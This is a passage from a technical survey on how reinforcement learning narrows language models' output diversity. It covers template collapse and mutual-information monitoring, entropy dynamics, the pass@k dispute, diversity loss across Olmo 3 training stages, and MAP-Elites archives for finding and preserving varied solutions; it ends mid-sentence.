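Policy entropy tracks the conditional entropy H(Z|X), which is the variety among reasoning texts for the same context. The mutual information I(X;Z) measures how much a reasoning text reveals about the context that produced it. In template collapse, the conditional entropy stays high while the mutual information falls towards zero.

For example, suppose an agent faces four equally common puzzles and has four equally likely reasoning texts for each, all specific to that puzzle. Training gradually replaces these with four generic texts that the agent uses for every puzzle.

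| | Own texts only | Half own, half generic | Generic texts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy given the puzzle, H(Z\|X) | 1.39 | 2.08 | 1.39 |
| Mutual information, I(X;Z) | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Total entropy, H(Z) | 2.77 | 2.77 | 1.39 |
| Chance that two texts for one puzzle differ | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.75 |

The conditional entropy is the same before and after the collapse and higher halfway through. Someone who logged only entropy would see a period of extra exploration followed by a return to normal, even though the reasoning had lost all connection with the puzzles. PCMD applied to the texts (last row) follows the same pattern as the entropy.

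### Estimating the mutual information

The exact mutual information is out of reach for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from a training batch. Take B contexts with G reasoning texts each. The model scores every text under every context, which gives $L_{i,k,j}$, the log-probability that it would have written text k of context i if it had seen context j instead. The estimate is

$$\hat I=\frac{1}{BG}\sum_{i,k}\frac{1}{|Z_{i,k}|}\Big[L_{i,k,i}-\log\frac{1}{B}\sum_j e^{L_{i,k,j}}\Big],$$

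where $|Z_{i,k}|$ is the length of the text in tokens. The first term in the brackets is the text's log-probability under its own context, and the second is its log-probability under a context drawn at random from the batch. In the example, the two terms are −1.39 and −2.77 before the collapse and both −1.39 afterwards, so the difference falls from 1.39 to 0.

A simpler version, retrieval accuracy, is the share of texts that are more probable under their own context than under any other. In the example it falls from 100% to 25%, which is what random guessing among four contexts would give. For monitoring, Wang and colleagues also divide the estimate by a running standard deviation of the second term to get a z-score. These measures don't require a second model, but they do require scoring each text under every context. A batch of 128 texts from eight contexts needs 1,024 scores, compared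 with 128 if each text is scored only under its own context.

The difference in brackets can't exceed log B, which is 2.08 for eight contexts. A text reaches that ceiling as soon as one distinctive detail, such as a copied coordinate, identifies its source, even if the rest is boilerplate. Dividing by length also means the estimate can rise simply because texts get shorter. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning became shorter during training in all eight settings they plotted. They interpret this as a sign of template collapse, but one of the eight is a run with their own remedy for it. They also define a version that doesn't divide by length, which is safer when lengths change.

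### How well it predicts success

Wang and colleagues describe seven test environments: FrozenLake, Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets, where a wrong push can be impossible to undo), mathematics problems with retries, the Countdown number puzzle, question answering by web search, a simulated online shop, and programming. Most runs trained a three-billion-parameter model for up to 400 updates, with 16 rollouts for each of eight prompts per update. Sokoban and FrozenLake rollouts last at most five turns, far fewer than a research agent takes.

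In ordinary training, retrieval accuracy fell well before the success rate did, while entropy rose. To compare the two as predictors of success, Wang and colleagues varied the entropy bonus, the penalty for departing from the starting model (the KL penalty) and the strength of a filter on prompts. Across these runs, z-scored mutual information had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14.

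They conclude that entropy correlates with success in the wrong direction, but correlations so close to zero mainly indicate that entropy is uninformative. The correlation between mutual information and success is also modest. With 20 runs, for example, a correlation of 0.39 would have a 95% interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.7. Part of this correlation also reflects the filter, which raised both mutual information and success, whereas changing the bonus or the penalty hardly affected mutual information.

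In individual Sokoban runs, retrieval accuracy and success rate were only loosely connected. A run that selected prompts by response length had a retrieval accuracy of 0.91, the highest in its comparison, but its success rate peaked at only 16%. The most successful run reached 45% with a retrieval accuracy of 0.36. High mutual information therefore doesn't prove that an agent reasons well, but a falling value is a reason to read its reasoning on several different tasks side by side.

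### Why templates might take over

Wang and colleagues attribute template collapse to a low signal-to-noise ratio in the updates. Let R be the reward of a rollout for prompt x, and s the gradient of the rollout's log-probability. They prove that the part of the update that comes from the reward satisfies

$$\lVert g_{\text{task}}(x)\rVert\le\sqrt{\text{Var}(R\mid x)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert s\rVert^2}.$$

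With rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate of P, the reward variance is P(1 − P), so the first factor, the standard deviation, falls from 0.5 at 50% success to about 0.1 at 99%. The entropy bonus and the KL penalty act regardless of the input and don't depend on the reward, so they don't weaken as the variance falls. The argument is that when the agent nearly always solves or nearly always fails most prompts, these two terms dominate the updates, and the reasoning drifts towards text that would fit any input.

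Four Sokoban agents were trained to test the role of reward variance, each on a different quarter of the prompts in every batch after the prompts were ranked by reward variance. From the highest-variance quarter to the lowest, success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%, and the mutual-information measure was 0.95, 0.93, 0.81 and 0.73, while entropy showed no such order.

The experiment supports a link between reward variance and input dependence, but it doesn't show that the entropy bonus and the KL penalty reduce input dependence. Another theorem in the paper implies that a policy close to its starting model has nearly the same mutual information as that model, so a KL penalty should help preserve input dependence. An entropy bonus is a more likely cause of the loss, since it encourages variety within each context but not differences between contexts.

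The sizes of the gradients also suggest that ordinary sampling noise may matter more than either regulariser. In *RAGEN-v2*, an earlier version of the paper, Wang, Gui and colleagues plot the reward part of the gradient on an axis that reaches 24 for PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second network to estimate expected reward. The axis for the bonus and penalty together reaches only 0.1. According to the caption, the reward part stays substantial even when reward variance is near zero.

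Their remedy, SNR-aware filtering, ranks the prompts in a batch by reward variance and updates the model only on the smallest set that makes up a chosen share of the total variance. If eight prompts have variances of 6, 5, 1, 0.3, 0.2 and three zeros, a 90% share keeps the first three. With PPO, the filter raised peak success from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on FrozenLake. It added at most 0.6 percentage points on the mathematics problems and Countdown, where success already exceeded 90%.

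Other results were weaker, with an average gain of 0.8 points over the four tasks for Dr. GRPO. For GRPO on FrozenLake, the earlier version of the paper reports a gain of 2.3 points and the later version a loss of 3.0. Both versions report an average GRPO gain of 3.7 points over the four tasks, which is consistent only with the 2.3-point gain. The filter also lost its advantage on FrozenLake when chance determined 80% or more of the moves, because reward variance then mostly reflects luck.

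The filter doesn't preserve variety as such. In one Sokoban comparison, it lowered entropy from 2.76 to 1.64 while raising retrieval accuracy from 0.54 to 0.84 and peak success from 17% to 38%.

### Entropy that falls and entropy that erupts

Lower entropy went with better reasoning in that comparison, but elsewhere it has accompanied stalled learning. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent whose policy entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. Only those two endpoints come from the logs, and Verma interpolated the curve between them. According to Verma, the rollouts grew alike, so rewards within each group stopped differing and learning stalled. But rewards can be equal even when behaviour differs, since ten different failed searches all earn 0. To confirm Verma's explanation, one would need to compare the agent's queries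 and pages from early and late in the run.

Verma trained a later version of the agent with limited updates on the tokens that contributed most to the narrowing. Its entropy fell from about 0.73 to 0.64, while accuracy on two question sets rose by 8.4 and 5.6 percentage points. Verma takes this as evidence that a controlled decline in entropy can be healthy. But if these are the 36-question sets that Verma used for validation at that stage, the gains amount to three and two more correct answers, and both are smaller than the margin of error of about 16 points that Verma gives for such sets.

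When Tai and colleagues trained a research agent, its entropy dropped sharply and its reward flattened before it reached its best performance. They resumed training from the step 20 checkpoint with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate, and validation scores rose above those of the original run. The plateau was therefore probably not the limit of what the model could learn. Whether the loss of entropy caused it is less clear, because the restart changed two settings at once. The last validation score, 42.3%, was also measured with a limit of 75 turns. With a limit of 50, the agent scored 35.7% on the same benchmark.

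Their rule for detecting a premature collapse is useful whatever the cause. It combines two conditions,

$$\bar H_{u-w}-\bar H_u\ge\delta_H\quad\text{and}\quad|\bar a_u-\bar a_{u-w}|\le\delta_a,$$

where $\bar H_u$ and $\bar a_u$ are moving averages of entropy and answer score at update u, w is the length of the window, and the two δ values are thresholds. Both conditions must hold for several checks in a row. A fall in entropy while scores are still rising doesn't trigger the rule.

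Entropy can also rise in bursts. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained agents on WebShop, the simulated online shop, and AlfWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. Entropy first fell as the agents learned to write valid actions, then repeatedly rose sharply and fell back. Li and colleagues attribute the bursts to the model representing correct and wrong rollouts similarly, so that an update against a wrong rollout also makes correct ones less likely.

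The group's average log-probability changes at a rate proportional to $\sum_j A_jc_j$, where $A_j$ is the advantage of rollout j and $c_j$ is the average inner product of its log-probability gradient with those of the group. For example, two correct rollouts with A = 1 and c = 2 and two wrong ones with A = −1 and c = 3 give −2, so the group becomes less likely. When the rollouts that lose probability are the more likely ones, the policy flattens and entropy rises. The rollouts then become less similar, so their gradients interfere less, and entropy falls until the policy narrows again.

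During the bursts, agents repeated sentences more often and more often selected product features that weren't on the page, so much of the extra entropy was evidently not useful variety. Adding a loss that pushes the internal representations of correct and wrong rollouts apart made training more stable and raised WebShop success by 3.13 points for one model, which supports the explanation. The same process might explain why Wang and colleagues saw entropy rise as retrieval accuracy fell in an ordinary training run. Logging mutual information throughout a burst would test this.

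### Variety in tools and actions

*Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026) studies a visual agent that can crop and enlarge part of an image before answering a question about the spatial layout of a scene. During ordinary training, the share of rollouts with at least one crop fell from about 20% to 2%, while accuracy rose from the starting model's 54.5% to 59.2%. The chance that two random rollouts differ in whether they crop therefore fell from about 0.32 to 0.04. A reward bonus for correct answers in rollouts that cropped raised the share with a crop to 100% and so reduced that chance to zero, while accuracy reached 59.9%.

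An agent trained without the tool reached 58.1%. Kim and colleagues infer that early crops help the agent learn even if it later stops making them. The 1.1-point gap is weak evidence for this, because a single accuracy on the benchmark's 5,250 questions has a margin of error of up to 1.3 points, not counting variation between training runs.

They also measured where the agent looked. At step 40 they sampled 50 rollouts per question and computed the average overlap between crops, defined as the area two crops share divided by the area they cover together. The average was 0.554 for ordinary training and 0.557 with the bonus, although the bonus led to roughly three times as many crops. For crops of equal size, both figures mean two crops share about 71% of their area.

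Adding an entropy term to the objective reduced the overlap to 0.494, or about 66% of the area. The crops remained as relevant to the question as before, on a measure that compares image and text. Accuracy rose to 62.9%, but tool use still fell to 3%. How often an agent uses a tool is therefore a poor guide to how varied that use is.

An agent that crops in 20% of rollouts overall might crop in a fifth of the rollouts for every question, or in all the rollouts for a fifth of the questions. The total entropy of the decision is 0.50 nats in both cases, but it is all variation within a question in the first case and all mutual information with the question in the second, as one would expect of an agent that uses the tool selectively. When a decision has only a few options, one can compute both parts from counts without scoring any text. Small samples inflate the estimated mutual information,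 so it helps to shuffle the rollouts among the questions, recompute it, and use the result as a baseline.

The number of turns is even easier to record. In a series of failed runs, Verma saw the turns per rollout spike about 15 steps before the reward fell. Verma suggests treating 1.5 times the usual number as a warning, but calibrated that threshold only on those runs. Turn counts also measure effort rather than variety. In the research agent, the average number of tool calls rose from 14.3 to 21.7 over a run in which policy entropy collapsed and had to be restored. Wrong rollouts used more calls than correct ones at every step plotted.

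### What to log

The log should keep each rollout's task, random seed, reasoning, actions with their arguments, observations and outcome. Verma's log for a search agent also records the identifiers of retrieved documents, whether the answer rests on them, and the type of failure. Researchers can then compute the following at every checkpoint, on a fixed set of tasks:

- **Reasoning:** entropy over the reasoning tokens, together with retrieval accuracy or the mutual-information estimate. The contexts should be the same each time, because both depend on how easy the contexts are to tell apart.
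- **Actions:** the share of rollouts that use each tool, the number of turns, and the overlap between queries or crops for the same task.
- **States:** the overlap between the sets of pages, files or positions that different rollouts for one task reach.
- **Results:** the success rate, and PCMD among accepted rollouts if the task has several acceptable results.

Entropy over the action tokens alone can be misleading. Kim and colleagues found that their agent's uncertainty was mainly in the reasoning before a crop, and much less in the crop's coordinates.

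| Pattern in the log | Possible meanings | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy falls while success rises | The agent is dropping wrong actions, or it is also losing alternative solutions | PCMD of actions or results among accepted rollouts |
| Entropy falls while success is flat | The policy narrowed too early, or the tasks are beyond the model | Whether failed rollouts repeat the same actions or fail in different ways |
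| Entropy holds or rises while mutual information falls | Template collapse | Reasoning from different tasks, side by side |
| Entropy jumps while success stalls or falls | Updates against wrong rollouts are suppressing correct ones, or an entropy bonus is too strong | Repeated sentences, invalid actions and invented observations |
| Tool use falls while success rises | The agent can manage without the tool, or it has learned to guess | Accuracy on tasks that can't be solved without the tool |
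| Turns per rollout jump | The agent has lost its strategy, or it has a larger turn limit | Repeated queries, and any change in the limit |

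## How much diversity reinforcement learning removes

Reinforcement learning usually reduces the variety among a model's correct answers, but the measured loss ranges from almost none of that variety to almost all of it. The loss depends on the task, the length of training and how much variety remained after the earlier stages of training.

### Small models before and after training

D'Aliberti and colleagues trained models with 0.5, one and three billion parameters on ModeBench. Each run covered one kind of task, with 16 rollouts per prompt and eight passes over the training problems. They repeated the runs with five random seeds. For the three-billion-parameter model, mean PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of three algorithms and five tasks.

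On the Python task, that model at first solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way, but as few as 22 after training with Dr. GRPO. Average accuracy rose over the same period, so the drop wasn't due to fewer correct answers overall, although the correct answers may have come from fewer problems. GRPO and Dr. GRPO reduced PCMD, averaged over tasks, by about 99% in the smallest model and by 51% to 65% in the two larger ones.

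After training with Dr. GRPO, even the wording of the smallest model's responses stopped varying on the Python task. The average number of distinct texts among eight responses to the same prompt fell from 7.99 to 1.00.

These conditions probably favour collapse, because the model trains repeatedly on a few hundred problems of one kind and writes only a short answer. Lee and colleagues trained under more ordinary conditions, with written reasoning and 100 steps of GRPO on the MATH dataset. Among 16 correct solutions to a problem, the average number of distinct approaches fell from 2.30 to 1.79 for a three-billion-parameter model and from 1.96 to 1.76 for a seven-billion-parameter one. Since this number can't fall below 1, the smaller model lost about 40% of what it could have lost and the larger one about 20%.

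The loss grew with training. After 200 steps, the smaller model had fallen to 1.45 approaches, a loss of 65% on the same scale. The measured loss also depends on the judge. With Claude Sonnet 5 instead of GPT-5.2, the smaller model fell from 2.13 to 1.79 approaches after 100 steps, a loss of 30%. The gap between the two model sizes is weaker evidence, because Lee and colleagues chose the test problems according to what the smaller model could solve.

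### Concentration in frontier models

D'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven frontier models on ModeBench, drawing eight responses per prompt. Mean PCMD corresponded to a range from 1.17 effective modes for Claude Opus 5 to 1.47 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered all 1,024 graph-colouring requests at the third difficulty level, but in 95% of pairs of answers to the same problem, both answers gave the same colouring. If it had used the known colourings equally often, about 19% of pairs would have matched.

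Drawing more responses added few modes. D'Aliberti and colleagues drew 512 responses from GPT-5.6 Sol for each of 480 problems. On the Python task, the responses contained an average of 3.75 modes at the first level, 1.44 at the second and 1.34 at the third. The Python problems have between 222 and 355 modes on average. On the algebra task, the responses contained 1.91 modes at the first level and about one at the other two, out of at least five. Responses varied most on the planning task, with five to seven modes out of about 17. Going from 256 to 512 responses added 0.6 to 0.7 modes on the planning task, at most 0.07 on the harder Python problems and almost none on the harder algebra problems.

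These results show that the models concentrate on a few answers, but they don't show that reinforcement learning caused this. D'Aliberti and colleagues had no checkpoints of these models from before reinforcement learning, so the concentration could equally have come from the initial training on text or from supervised fine-tuning.

Diversity also depends on whether the model uses explicit reasoning. Switching reasoning off raised PCMD from 0.15 to 0.36 for Grok 4.3 and from 0.29 to 0.43 for Kimi K3, but lowered it from 0.23 to 0.15 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that works through a graph in a fixed order may reach the same valid colouring every time. The prompts ask for one answer, so the test doesn't show how many different answers a model could produce if asked for several.

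### Which stage of training narrows the answers

Attributing a loss to reinforcement learning requires a checkpoint from just before it. The developers of Olmo 3, a family of open models, have released checkpoints from every stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 of them, all with seven billion parameters. They descend from one base model along three routes:

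- **Think** models write out their reasoning before answering. They go through supervised fine-tuning on solutions from two teacher models, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning.
- **Instruct** models answer directly. They start from the fine-tuned Think model and go through the same three stages, with fine-tuning data from more varied sources.
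- **RL-Zero** models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 outputs per prompt on each of 15 tasks, from summarisation to programming, and averaged the distance between the outputs' embeddings. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
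|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct had lost most of their diversity before reinforcement learning began. Instruct's figure of −38 is relative to the base model. Instruct starts from the fine-tuned Think model, which had already lost 62%, so its own fine-tuning restored 24 points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this recovery mainly to the broader data, but note that retraining a collapsed model may also have an effect.

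The loss of diversity varies widely between tasks, which the averages do not show. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the reinforcement learning stage removed diversity from Instruct equal to 37% of the base model's. The RL-Zero models seem to have lost very little, but their accuracy on that benchmark had also improved little. It ranged from 50% to 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Their 93% retention of diversity is therefore poor evidence of how much diversity successful training removes.

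Some of the loss is only the disappearance of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues recomputed the decline in distances between answers using only correct ones. On instructions with a checkable format, 83% of the original decline remained, compared with 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% on two programming benchmarks.

They also removed the Think models' reasoning before measuring, so the results concern only final answers. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) examines the reasoning itself in a series of Olmo 3 checkpoints. For each problem in six mathematics benchmarks, Zhou and Li computed the entropy of the first calculation across rollouts. The average was 1.19 after supervised fine-tuning, 1.27 after DPO and 1.14 after reinforcement learning. In these models, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 51% to 61% with only a small loss of variety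 at the start of the reasoning.

Supervised fine-tuning can also reduce diversity on its own. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter model for ten passes over rephrased word problems and sampled 100 solutions to each test problem. As training continued, the solutions contained fewer distinct answers and fewer distinct sequences of arithmetic operations.

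Those measures include wrong solutions, so they would fall even if training removed only errors. But pass@32 also declined after an early peak. Removing errors can't cause that, so some problems must have become harder for the model to solve.

Dang and colleagues also explain why later reinforcement learning doesn't restore the variety. Suppose the objective includes a KL penalty of strength β. The best policy then gives output y a probability proportional to

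$$p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $p_0(y)$ is its starting probability and r(y) its reward. Every correct output has the same reward, so its probability grows by the same factor, and the ratios among correct outputs stay as they were. A model that starts with its correct answers split 95/5 between two strategies ends with the same split. Without the penalty, Dang and colleagues prove that the policy settles on one strategy. Both results assume that training can adjust each strategy separately, so they don't rule out a small recovery like the one in the Think models.

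Supervised fine-tuning does not have to reduce diversity either. Zhou and Li fine-tuned a model on program-generated solutions to Countdown puzzles. The model produced 47% of all valid solutions to the test problems when trained on one solution per problem, and 77% when trained on eight. The diversity a model still has when reinforcement learning begins therefore depends heavily on the examples used for fine-tuning.

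### Where in a solution the variety disappears

A program can list every valid solution to a Countdown puzzle, so Zhou and Li could measure solution coverage, the share of those solutions that appear in 320 rollouts. They trained a three-billion-parameter model using PPO and tested it on 150 problems.

| Checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
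| Step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| Step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Zhou and Li report that coverage fell by up to 67%, which is the drop from step 50 to step 275. They chose step 50 as the baseline because fewer than 3% of the untrained model's outputs had a valid format. Training first taught the model the format, which let more solutions through, and then concentrated on a few of them. Someone who compared only the first and last checkpoints would have found a slight gain in coverage. (The paper's text gives a more than fiftyfold rise in pass@1 between steps 50 and 275, but its table shows a rise of less than sixfold.)

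Part of the decline comes from problems that the model stopped solving altogether, but coverage also fell from 56% to 29% on the 58 problems that it solved at both steps. In a separate series of checkpoints trained with GRPO, coverage also fell, from 47% at step 25 to 27% at step 450, while pass@1 rose from 12% to 43%.

Zhou and Li grouped solutions by their opening (the first number and operator) to find where in a solution the change occurs. For example, with the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, both 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5 open with "4 ×". They then scored a fixed set of valid solutions under an early and a late checkpoint of each run.

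In the PPO run, the log-probability of these solutions fell by an average of 4.50 per token before the first operator, but by only 0.28 per token after it. This made a typical token before the first operator about 90 times less likely, and a typical later token about 1.3 times less likely. In the GRPO run, the average fall per token was 8.08 before the first operator and 0.71 after it.

A solution can disappear because the model no longer starts it or because it can no longer finish it. Zhou and Li separated these possibilities by writing the opening themselves and letting the model continue. Twenty-eight openings had led to solutions at step 50 of the PPO run but never appeared in the 320 rollouts at step 275. Given one of these openings, the later model completed a valid solution 53% of the time, about as often as the earlier model (48%), so these solutions had disappeared because the model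 no longer started them.

The model may therefore still be able to produce a mode that is missing from hundreds of rollouts, but prompting for it may not be enough to bring it back. When Zhou and Li prompted the late model to use a different method, coverage on 100 test problems rose only from 11.1% to 12.5%. Averaging the weights of its later layers with those from step 50 raised coverage to 15.2% with no loss of accuracy.

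A Countdown solution has only six to ten tokens after its opening, which makes the opening unusually important. Zhou and Li therefore also compared base models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters with versions of them trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The entropy of the first calculation fell by 30% in the smaller model and 41% in the larger one.

On one word problem, 10 of the smaller base model's 59 correct solutions worked backwards from the final total. After reinforcement learning, none of 64 rollouts did so, and 53 began with the same equation. When Zhou and Li supplied first calculations that only the base model had produced, the trained model reached the right answer 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on harder problems from MATH. The trained model could usually still work from these first calculations, although longer solutions leave more room for later mistakes.

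### The dispute over pass@k

Much of the debate about what reinforcement learning removes has used pass@k rather than counts of distinct solutions. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) summarises the two sides. Yue and colleagues found that training raises pass@1 but that the base model overtakes the trained one when k is large. They concluded that training redistributes probability among existing abilities without adding new ones. Liu and colleagues argued that longer training does extend what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of the base model.

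The paper proves that the pass@k curves of the base and trained models cross exactly when training makes the model worse at hard problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Suppose the base model solves every problem 5% of the time, while the trained model solves half of them 90% of the time and the rest never. The trained model leads by 45% to 5% at pass@1, but the base model is ahead from k = 14 onwards and leads by 96% to 50% at pass@64. If training had raised the success rate on every problem, the trained model would lead at every k.

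Later work has examined which problems models gain or lose the ability to solve during training. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting how many problems the base model solved but the trained model did not, since pass@1 can rise despite these losses. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some unsolved problems became solvable while an increasing number of others became unsolvable. Training only on problems with no success in eight rollouts raised pass@256 above the base model's, whereas training on problems with more successes could lower it. Pass@256 can therefore fall over a whole benchmark even when the model improves on some of its problems.

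Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training builds new composite skills by improving steps that the model can already perform. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time, it solves the whole problem 0.1% of the time, and its pass@256 is 22%. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model solves the problem 35% of the time. One could call this improvement a new skill or a more reliable use of old ones.

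*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the second description, concluding that training changes the distribution of outputs but not the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the dispute unresolved and suggests that the outcome depends on how close a task is to the base model's limits.

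Settling this dispute would still not show how many ways a model has of solving a problem, because pass@k depends only on the success rate for each problem. For k = 2, the average over problems is exactly

$$\text{pass@}2=1-(1-\bar P)^2-\text{Var}(P),$$

where $\bar P$ is the mean success rate and Var(P) is its variance across problems. Dang and colleagues describe the same trade-off for general k. Pass@k falls when success becomes more uneven across problems and the mean doesn't rise enough to compensate.

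In four training runs, variety fell whether pass@k rose, stayed level or declined.

| Training run | Pass@1 | Pass@k | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, GRPO, 3 billion parameters | 15% → 28% | k = 32: 60% → 64% | approaches among 16 correct solutions: 2.30 → 1.79 |
| Lee and colleagues, GRPO, 7 billion parameters | 19% → 37% | k = 32: 67% → 72% | approaches among 16 correct solutions: 1.96 → 1.76 |
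| Zhou and Li, mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 38% → 51% | k = 64: 75% → 76% | rollouts with distinct calculations: 78% → 44% |
| Zhou and Li, Countdown with GRPO | 12% → 43% | k = 64: 63% → 57% | solution coverage: 47% → 27% |

The comparisons aren't equally strict. Lee and colleagues measured pass@k on OlympiadBench but approaches on problems from MATH, and the distinct calculations in the third row can include some from wrong rollouts. Even so, the pass@k column alone would have given no reason to suspect a loss of diversity in the first three runs.

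Pass@k can also fall on a hard problem that has only one correct solution, and so no variety to lose. If the model's chance of finding that solution drops from 2% to zero, pass@64 drops from 73% to zero.

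## Quality-diversity archives for measuring and keeping solutions

The Countdown model that Zhou and Li trained could still finish solutions whose openings it had stopped producing. Ordinary sampling rarely turns up such solutions, but a directed search can find them. Quality-diversity algorithms search for many good solutions that differ in chosen features and keep them in an archive. An archive can list the solutions a model can produce. Since 2026, researchers have also used archives during reinforcement learning to keep training from eliminating those solutions.

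### From novelty search to MAP-Elites

Most search algorithms repeatedly modify their best solutions and keep the improvements, so they can get stuck when the route to the best solution leads through worse ones. Novelty search ignores performance. The user defines a distance between behaviours, and the algorithm favours solutions that behave differently from those it has already found, until one happens to solve the task. This works poorly when the space of behaviours is very large. A later version, novelty search with local competition, also rewards performance, but compares each solution only with its 15 nearest neighbours in behaviour. A slow robot with an unusual gait then competes with robots that move similarly rather than with the fastest robot overall.

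MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced at length in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, replaces the neighbours with a fixed grid. The user chooses a performance measure and a behaviour descriptor, the features that decide which cell of the grid a solution belongs to. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Generate some solutions at random, measure the performance and features of each, and place it in its cell. If several belong in one cell, keep the best.
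2. Pick an occupied cell at random and take its solution, called an elite.
3. Make a changed copy of the elite, or combine it with a second one.
4. Measure the new solution. It takes its cell if the cell is empty or if the current occupant performs worse.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

Suppose the task is to write a database query that finds the away team with the most goals in a match. The descriptor records whether the query joins tables or nests one query inside another, and whether it finds the most goals by sorting or by computing a maximum, so the grid has four cells. If the first query joins and sorts, a variant that joins and computes a maximum fills a second cell. Another query that joins and sorts replaces the first only if it scores higher. Queries that use a common approach therefore can't displace one that uses a rare approach, however many are generated.

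Searching all the cells at once also helps to fill each of them. When Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of individual elites, they often found ancestors in distant parts of the grid. In their preliminary experiments with small neural networks, MAP-Elites filled more cells than an evolutionary algorithm that selected for performance alone, and its best network performed better.

The number of features limits the method because the number of cells grows exponentially with it. With ten levels per feature, two features give 100 cells and six give a million. *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive* (Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret, 2016) avoids this growth by dividing the feature space into a fixed number of regions, chosen by the user. Each region becomes broader as features are added, so it may contain solutions that a finer grid would separate.

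### What an archive measures

The simplest summary of an archive is the share of cells filled, out of those that it is possible to fill. The QD-score also takes performance into account by adding up the performance f of every elite:

$$\text{QD-score}=\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{filled cells}} f(e_c),$$

where $e_c$ is the elite in cell c. With ten fillable cells, a run that fills six at a performance of 0.5 has a share of 60% and a QD-score of 3.0. A run that fills four at 0.9 has a share of only 40% but a QD-score of 3.6. Mouret and Clune's main criterion, global reliability, is close to a normalised QD-score. It divides each elite's performance by the best that any run achieved in that cell, counts an empty cell as zero, and averages over all cells that at least one run filled.

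When a verifier gives rewards of 0 and 1, every archived solution has a performance of 1, so the QD-score equals the number of filled cells, which is richness. In the earlier example of a policy whose leading mode grew from 40% to 90% of its correct answers, an archive with one cell for each of the five modes could be full both before and after training. Its QD-score would be 5 each time, although the Hill number of order 2 fell from 3.77 to 1.23. An archive shows which solutions a search can find but doesn't record how often the policy uses them, which a Hill number takes into account.

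An archive can also hold more variety than ordinary sampling would reveal. If an approach has a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in each rollout, a sample of 512 rollouts will include it about 0.5% of the time. A prompt that describes the approach might produce it on the first attempt, and it would then fill a cell like any other. A full archive is therefore good evidence that a model can still carry out these approaches when asked, but poor evidence that a user will ever see them.

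The number of filled cells also depends on the search budget. Moussa and colleagues built an archive of SQL queries for 1,000 questions, in which 8,000 initial samples filled 1,132 cells and 72,000 candidates filled 2,708. The last 32,000 candidates still added 583 cells, so the search was far from exhausting the queries the model could write. Two archives are comparable only if they were built with the same descriptor and the same number of attempts.

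A fixed archive is probably more useful than a new one for measuring the effect of training. Researchers can build it from the starting model, then sample the trained policy with the ordinary prompt and count the cells it still reaches, with the starting model's own count as the ceiling. They can also compute the probability of each elite under both models, as Zhou and Li did with their fixed set of Countdown solutions, to detect a decline long before a mode disappears from the samples.

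### Building the archive before training

EliteReplay, a method by Moussa and colleagues, uses MAP-Elites to collect solutions from the starting model and then trains the model on them throughout the run. They trained Qwen3.5-4B-Base, which has four billion parameters, on 5,000 questions from BIRD, a collection of questions about real databases. They built a separate archive for each of 1,000 of these questions.

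The descriptor defines each cell by a label for the query's approach and by features that a program extracts from the query's syntax, such as joins and subqueries. A second language model, the labeler, generated 24 approach labels from correct sample queries. The labels include "existence check" and "sort and limit", and some describe approaches that the samples didn't contain.

For each question, the frozen starting model first wrote eight queries, then made eight more attempts in each of eight rounds. For each of these later attempts, the algorithm chose a target approach that suited the question, preferably one without an elite, and gave the model the question, a description of the target and an existing correct query to modify. The algorithm assigned each new query that passed the verifier to the cell for the approach it actually used, even if that wasn't the one requested. If the cell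 already had an elite, the new query replaced it only if it was shorter. Of the 72,000 candidates, 38,139 passed. Moussa and colleagues chose 1,500 of the elites for replay, covering 780 questions, or about two per question.

Training combines the usual GRPO loss with a replay loss on a batch $\mathcal{E}$ of archived solutions:

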